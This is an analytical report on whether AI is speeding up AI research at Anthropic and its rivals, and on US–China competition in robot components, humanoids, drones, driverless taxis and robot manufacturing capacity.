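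Anthropic's public and private statements were somewhat inconsistent. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report said a factor above 2 was plausible. The company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

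Small differences around 2 matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Under the policy, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" if capabilities are improving twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

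### What AI still does badly in research

AI has sped up coding more visibly than any other part of AI research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

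Models are weaker at deciding what to work on. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest tests of public models. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

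Reinforcement learning is probably part of the reason AI is worse at choosing research directions than at writing code. A program can check in seconds whether code runs, but a developer may need months to find out whether a research direction was good. As long as this weakness lasts, companies will depend on a few experienced people to choose the experiments. Rivals can hire those people, but they can't use a model that a company keeps private.

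### Whether followers are speeding up too

Doubling its pace widens Anthropic's lead only if its rivals speed up less. METR found an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times for all developers' models. The difference may mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

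Some of Anthropic's extra speed may also have come from catching up with OpenAI, which set most of the records on Epoch AI's index until June 2026. A company that comes from behind to take the lead has to improve faster than the frontier, whatever the reason. OpenAI presumably used AI in its research too, but Anthropic still passed it.

Progress has also sped up across the field. Epoch AI finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model within about four months of OpenAI, so the acceleration spread quickly. However, it came from a new method and not from AI doing the research.

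If the lag of open-weight developers has broadly held, as AISI found, they must have sped up too. A follower that stays four months behind an accelerating leader goes through the same acceleration four months later. Release dates can't show how Moonshot and Z.ai sped up. They may have used AI in their own research, copied American models, or both.

If American companies stopped selling their best models, a developer that relied on copying them would slow down, but one that used its own models for research could carry on with AI researchers about as good as the leader's had been four months earlier.

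Even then, the capability gap could grow, because the same lag in months amounts to more points when the frontier moves faster. If the pace doubled three times, from 14 to 112 points a year, a four-month lag would grow from about 5 points to 37.

To stay only four months behind at that speed, a follower would need enough chips to run its AI researchers and test their ideas. Chinese developers are already short of chips, and if the November rule on foreign data centres makes the shortage worse, they could fall further behind even if their researchers understand every method Anthropic uses.

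## Whether robots can be copied as fast as software

Chinese AI developers are short of chips, but American companies are behind in robot manufacturing. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Chinese companies had 95% of the world market for humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. An American company can copy a robot's software about as easily as a Chinese company can copy a language model, but it can't get motors, or the factories that make them, by copying files.

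### What goes into a robot

A humanoid's most important moving parts are its joints. Xinhua's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026), the text of a Chinese government announcement, defines an integrated joint as a module that includes a motor, a gearbox, an encoder and a driver. The gearbox turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The encoder measures the joint's position, and the driver controls the current to the motor.

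| Part | Leading makers | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Many companies in China, Japan, Europe and the United States | Easy, apart from the magnets inside |
| Magnets | China makes about 90% of the strongest kind | Very hard |
| Precision gears | Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | Hard, because small errors make a joint loose or wear it out |
| Sensors | Sony (Japan) for camera chips, Hesai and RoboSense (China) for laser sensors | Fairly easy, at a higher price |
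| Batteries | CATL and BYD (China), LG (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | Possible, though China makes most of the world's cells |
| Computer chips | Nvidia (United States), which also supplies many Chinese robot makers | Hard |

The strong magnets that let a motor be small and powerful contain rare-earth metals. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export restrictions on these magnets were affecting Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. According to Ferra.ru's *Производство роботов Tesla Optimus замедлилось из-за ограничений Китая* (2025), the Chinese government wanted an assurance that the magnets would have no military use, and an export licence could take weeks to months. Tesla could use weaker magnets, but its motors would then be heavier for the same strength.

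For most other parts, the difficulty is price. Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the actuators that move one humanoid's limbs cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere. The $36,000 difference is more than the price of a whole H2, a humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree sells for $29,900 before tax and shipping.

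### Who makes and uses factory robots

Nearly all the robots at work in factories are still ordinary industrial machines, such as the arms that weld cars. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 5 million of them in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives the federation's figures for China, and 李 (2026), in *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*, gives those for three other large markets:

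| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Nearly 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |

China installed 59% of the world's new robots, about nine times as many as the United States. Installations in the European Union fell by 11%, according to Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. But other countries still use more robots per worker than China. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* ranked South Korea first in 2026, with 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, followed by Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469. The world average is 152.

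Chinese companies also made 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025. Even without their exports, that was nearly a third of all the new robots in the world. But their share of the Chinese market fell from about 57.5% to 55% that year, because their sales there grew by 15% while foreign companies' sales grew by 27%. Part of the reason may be that car factories, which have long favoured Japanese and European robots for welding and painting, installed 38% more robots than the year before.

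A follower with enough money can also buy a leader. The Chinese appliance maker Midea took over KUKA, one of Germany's best-known robot makers, in 2016 and 2017. China exported more industrial robots than it imported for the first time in 2025.

### Who makes humanoids

Analysts disagree about how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, Counterpoint Research (2026) more than 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. Many of the estimates rely on manufacturers' own figures. But Smart Analytics Global and IDC agree that hardly any companies outside China are selling many humanoids. Smart Analytics Global puts the Chinese share at over 97%, according to GDN Online.

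The leading companies can change places quickly. Counterpoint Research's shares for the third quarter, which Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports, are very different from those for the first half of the year:

| Company | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43% | 28.8% |
| Unitree | 31% | 26.1% |
| UBTech | 4.4% | 19.8% |
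| Galbot | 5% | 5.0% |
| Booster Robotics | Under 3% | 5.3% |

The top five companies are all Chinese. Their shares alone give a score of about 2,860 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration in the first half and 1,960 in the third quarter, so the market became much less concentrated in a few months. When the index is calculated by country, China's share alone gives a score of more than 9,000, so China has a secure lead even though no single Chinese company does.

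American companies sell very few humanoids. In 2025 AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, while Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to Fortune (2026). The American robots may still be competitive. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* cites an industry report that ranks Figure AI and Tesla in the top tier for product competitiveness, alongside AgiBot, UBTech and Unitree.

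The Chinese companies have a large price advantage. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) lists Unitree's cheapest humanoid at $4,900 and its best-selling G1 at $13,500. The humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 had an average price of about 166,400 yuan, or roughly $24,000. But low prices leave less profit on each sale. Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026) reports that Unitree's revenue rose by 56% in the first nine months of 2026, while its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by about 5.7 percentage points.

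So far, few humanoids do the work of a factory employee. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13%, or about 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing. Factories install roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months. Unitree earned only 9% of its humanoid revenue from industry in the first three quarters of 2025.

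The market that would matter most, for humanoids that can do many ordinary jobs, has therefore hardly begun. Golder and Tellis found that companies did best if they led when a market started to grow quickly, even if others had entered it first. American companies with better software could still lead at that point, but they would need to make hundreds of thousands of robots soon after the software became good enough. Many of today's Chinese companies may not survive until then. There are more than 200 of them, and investment in the industry fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October.

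### How to copy a robot, and what is hard to copy

A rival can buy a G1 for $13,500 and take it apart. Its engineers can measure the gears, identify the chips and see how the cables run through the joints. They can then order many of the same parts from the same suppliers. Tesla does this to some extent, since it uses many Chinese components in Optimus. A rival can also hire people who have built robots and know which designs failed.

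These methods have worked quickly within China. AgiBot, founded in early 2023, shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than Unitree, founded in 2016. China took much longer to develop stealth fighters, partly because it couldn't buy one to take apart.

A dismantled robot doesn't show how the manufacturer hardened the gears, how many faulty ones it threw away or how it brought the cost down. Manufacturers learn these things mainly by making a lot of robots. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number made doubles:

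cost of unit n = cost of first unit × n^(−b)

If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, b is 0.32. AgiBot says it has sold more than 20,000 robots. A company that has made 500 is a little over five doublings behind, so if both companies follow this curve, AgiBot can make the same robot for about 30% of the smaller company's cost. The real difference could be smaller, because part of the experience belongs to the joint and battery suppliers, which also sell to AgiBot's rivals. An American company that could no longer buy from these suppliers would lose that benefit.

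Experience is even more valuable because of yield, the share of products made without defects. If a humanoid has 30 joints and 99% of new joints work, only 74% of the finished robots will have no faulty joint. If 99.9% of the joints work, the figure rises to 97%. A rival that quickly copies the joint's design can still spend years finding out why 1% of its joints fail.

China has begun to restrict exports of robots and know-how. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence for some legged robots, such as heavy robot dogs (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). The rule covers, for example, robots that weigh at least 80 kilograms with their batteries or can run at 20 kilometres an hour. The government's stated reason is that the robots could have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

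Modern Robotics reports a worry that the rule's controls on joints could set back Tesla, but the official text suggests that this danger is small for now. The rule covers powerful joints only if the manufacturer designed them specially for a controlled robot, and it excludes two-legged robots unless they can combine into a controlled machine. A joint designed for an ordinary humanoid should therefore not need a licence.

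The controls on software and know-how are much broader, because they apply to every kind of legged robot. They cover operating systems, simulators, systems for collecting data and training models, and methods for designing robot arms and hands. A Chinese engineer who helped an American company design a humanoid's hand might need a licence. China still sells followers most humanoids, but it is restricting the knowledge that is hardest for them to get by taking a robot apart.

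In July the United States' communications regulator also restricted this trade by limiting imports of foreign humanoids. *US moves to curb Chinese humanoid robots, opening a new front* (Li, 2026) attributes the limits to concerns about national security and data privacy. They reduce cheap competition for American manufacturers at home, but they also make robots more expensive for American research laboratories. Chinese companies lose sales too. Unitree earned 44% of its main revenue abroad in 2025, according to *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (Xinhua, 2026).

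### How DJI kept its lead in small drones

The Shenzhen company DJI has dominated the market for small camera drones for more than ten years. Most estimates put its share of world sales at 70% or more. It released its first Phantom, which was ready to fly out of the box, in 2013. Rivals could buy a Phantom and take it apart, and several well-funded American companies tried to compete.

3D Robotics launched its Solo drone in 2015. The Solo carried a camera made by GoPro on a stabilising mount that arrived late. DJI meanwhile cut its prices, and 3D Robotics stopped making drones in 2016. GoPro then launched its own drone, recalled it because some lost power in flight, and left the market in 2018. Skydio, an American company whose drones were very good at avoiding obstacles, stopped selling to consumers in 2023 to concentrate on businesses and governments.

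DJI designed the camera, stabiliser, radio link and flight controls itself, so it could improve them together. Its suppliers were nearby in Shenzhen, which let its engineers test a new part within days. It also sold far more drones than anyone else, which lowered the cost of each one, and it spent much of the money from sales on new models. By the time a rival had matched one Phantom model, DJI was usually selling the next. This is the strongest case in robotics for a lasting lead, since patents and secrecy seem to have mattered much less than speed and cost.

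DJI's rivals also depended on Chinese parts. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, a California drone maker, which lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone for several months. A shortage of one part that costs a small fraction of a drone's price can keep a company from shipping a good design properly.

The war in Ukraine shows that drones are much easier to copy when the parts are for sale. Ukraine had almost no drone industry before the Russian invasion of 2022, but in 2024 it made more than two million drones, mostly small, simple ones with many Chinese components. DJI's lead in camera drones didn't prevent this, because a drone that flies once towards a target doesn't need a good camera or a long life. Humanoids could develop similarly, with one or two companies making the best machines and dozens assembling cheap ones from the same joints.

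### Whether robot software spreads more easily

Robot developers increasingly use models that turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into a series of movements. Many have published the weights of such models. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, and Nvidia did so in 2025, and Unitree released a model with 6 billion parameters in September 2026. Anyone can download these weights as easily as those of Kimi K3.

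A downloaded model usually needs more training before it works well on a different robot. The new robot may have longer arms, weaker motors or a camera in a different place, so the same commands will move its hand somewhere else. Developers record extra examples on their own robot and fine-tune the model with them. This takes much less work than training a model from the beginning, but it still makes robot models harder to spread than text-only models.

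Examples for training robots are scarce. A language model can learn from trillions of words that people have already put on the internet, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard a hand presses on a wet glass. Developers often have to pay a person to guide a robot through a task by remote control while the robot records the images and movements, so an hour of work gives at most an hour of data.

Unitree reportedly trained its model on about 2,500 hours of real-world data. Ten robots could record that much in about a month of eight-hour days, so a university could easily collect it. AgiBot says it has more than 1,000 robots working in Chinese factories. If each recorded eight hours a day, they would produce more than 8,000 hours of data daily, over three times Unitree's total.

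Large fleets could therefore give their owners far more data than anyone else has. But most of the data would show the same few movements, and a robot that has already handled thousands of identical boxes learns little from another. The useful data comes from failures and unfamiliar objects. Factory owners may also refuse to let a supplier keep recordings of their production lines. Simulators can replace some of the data at low cost and have worked well for teaching robots to walk, but they are less accurate for soft or slippery objects.

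A rival could also buy the leader's robots and record what they do. This resembles distillation but is much slower. MiniMax could collect answers from Claude through thousands of accounts at once, while a rival copying a robot has to wait for it to finish folding each shirt. The rival would have to buy more robots to collect examples faster.

China's lead in making robot bodies may become a lead in training data, since some of the robots it makes go to centres set up to produce that data. But American companies with better models could need less data for each new task. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects robots to have a breakthrough like ChatGPT's within one to three years. If he is right, developers will learn fairly soon whether better models or more data matters more.

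### Driverless taxis as a test

Driverless taxis have operated in public longer than any other robots, so they are a test of whether a fleet's data protects its owner from competitors. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The Chinese company Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. Waymo's lead was therefore 22 months, more than five times as long as Kimi K3's lag behind the best American models.

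The lead then shrank. Waymo reached 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and Baidu reached 250,000 driverless rides a week about six months later. By the end of 2025, these were the approximate figures for three of the largest services:

| Company | Cars | Rides a week | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,500 | 450,000 | 5 American metropolitan areas |
| Baidu | More than 1,000 | 250,000 | 22 cities, including some with only tests |
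| Pony.ai | 1,160 | Not published | 4 large Chinese cities, with tests abroad |

Baidu still gave far fewer rides than Waymo, but it had cut Waymo's lead from 22 months to about six. It did this without Waymo's recordings because it could collect its own on Chinese roads, where Waymo doesn't operate. The comparison is weak evidence of which cars drive better, because traffic, speeds and local rules differ, and the companies publish different amounts of information about accidents.

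Tesla's experience is also evidence against the idea that the largest fleet wins. Tesla can collect recordings from millions of customers' cars, many more cars than Waymo has ever had on the road. Yet it didn't start a taxi service until June 2025, in Austin, and at first it put an employee in every car. Waymo's cars carry laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, and the company had spent years testing them in a few places. The kind of data and the quality of the testing seem to have mattered more than the number of miles.

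Although followers have narrowed the gap, few companies are left. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business. A little over a year earlier, one of the taxis had dragged a pedestrian. A developer has to pay for years of testing before it can collect fares, and one serious accident can end the project. This history fits the view that high costs will leave AI to a few companies better than the view that one company will get far ahead of all its rivals.

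Each additional taxi costs money too. Baidu's current model costs about $28,000, and outside estimates for Waymo's older Jaguars are several times higher. The cheaper car lets Baidu expand its fleet with less capital, just as cheap joints help Unitree. But American rules ban Chinese software in connected cars from the 2027 model year, so Baidu can't use its lower costs to take Waymo's customers in Phoenix.

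### Whether robots that build robots would favour the largest industrial base

If robots could do all the work of making more robots, their number could grow without more human workers. Some robots already do part of this work, such as those that assemble other robots at the Japanese manufacturer Yaskawa. But people still mine the metals, build the factories and make most of the parts.

How fast the number of robots could double depends on how much new equipment each robot makes in a year, compared with the value of the robot and the equipment that supports it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot costs $25,000 and needs a $75,000 share of factories, mines and power stations. If each robot produces $25,000 of equipment a year beyond what repairs require, the total stock of robots and supporting equipment grows by 25% a year and doubles in just over three years. If better software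 makes each robot twice as productive, the stock doubles in 1.7 years. For the stock to double in one year, as Davidson expects soon after AGI, each robot would have to produce $100,000 of equipment a year.

A country with more factories and robots would start such a race with a lead. China installed about 9.2 times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025, a gap of 3.2 doublings. If installations doubled every year in both countries, the United States would reach China's present level in a little over three years, but China would still be installing about 9.2 times as many.

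To catch up, the United States would have to increase its installations faster than China. Even if it doubled them every nine months and China every twelve, it would need nearly ten years to draw level. A large lead in AI might make that growth possible, provided that the software made American robots much more productive and China couldn't copy it. The evidence from language models suggests that keeping China from copying the software for ten years would be hard.

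Robot installations may overstate China's advantage, because China has been building factories quickly and the United States has not. China has nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing output and the United States about 17%, so the United States is less than one doubling behind. Adding the output of Japan, Germany and South Korea to America's would close most of the gap. As in Davidson's argument about trading blocs, much would depend on whether America's allies shared their factories and machine tools with it.

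The supply of every necessary part also has to keep pace. Suppose the number of robots could double every year but the supply of magnets could double only every five years. After five years, factories could build 32 times as many robots but would have enough magnets for only twice as many. Engineers would find ways to use fewer magnets, but closing the gap would require cutting the amount in each robot by 94%. New mines often take more than ten years to open, and a chip factory takes several years to build and bring up to a good yield. Robots could work on the construction day and night, but concrete would still need time to set and some tests would still take months.

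The number of robots is far from doubling every year. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, a rate that would double it in eight years. The International Federation of Robotics expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, but from a very small number, and people did most of the work of building the robots.

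A shortage of chips could slow down China, the country with the most factories. Robots need chips to run advanced software, and developers need many more to train it. China could build millions of robot bodies and be unable to give them the best software. The United States could have that software but wait years for enough bodies. Either country could buy what it lacks from the other, unless their governments keep restricting the trade.
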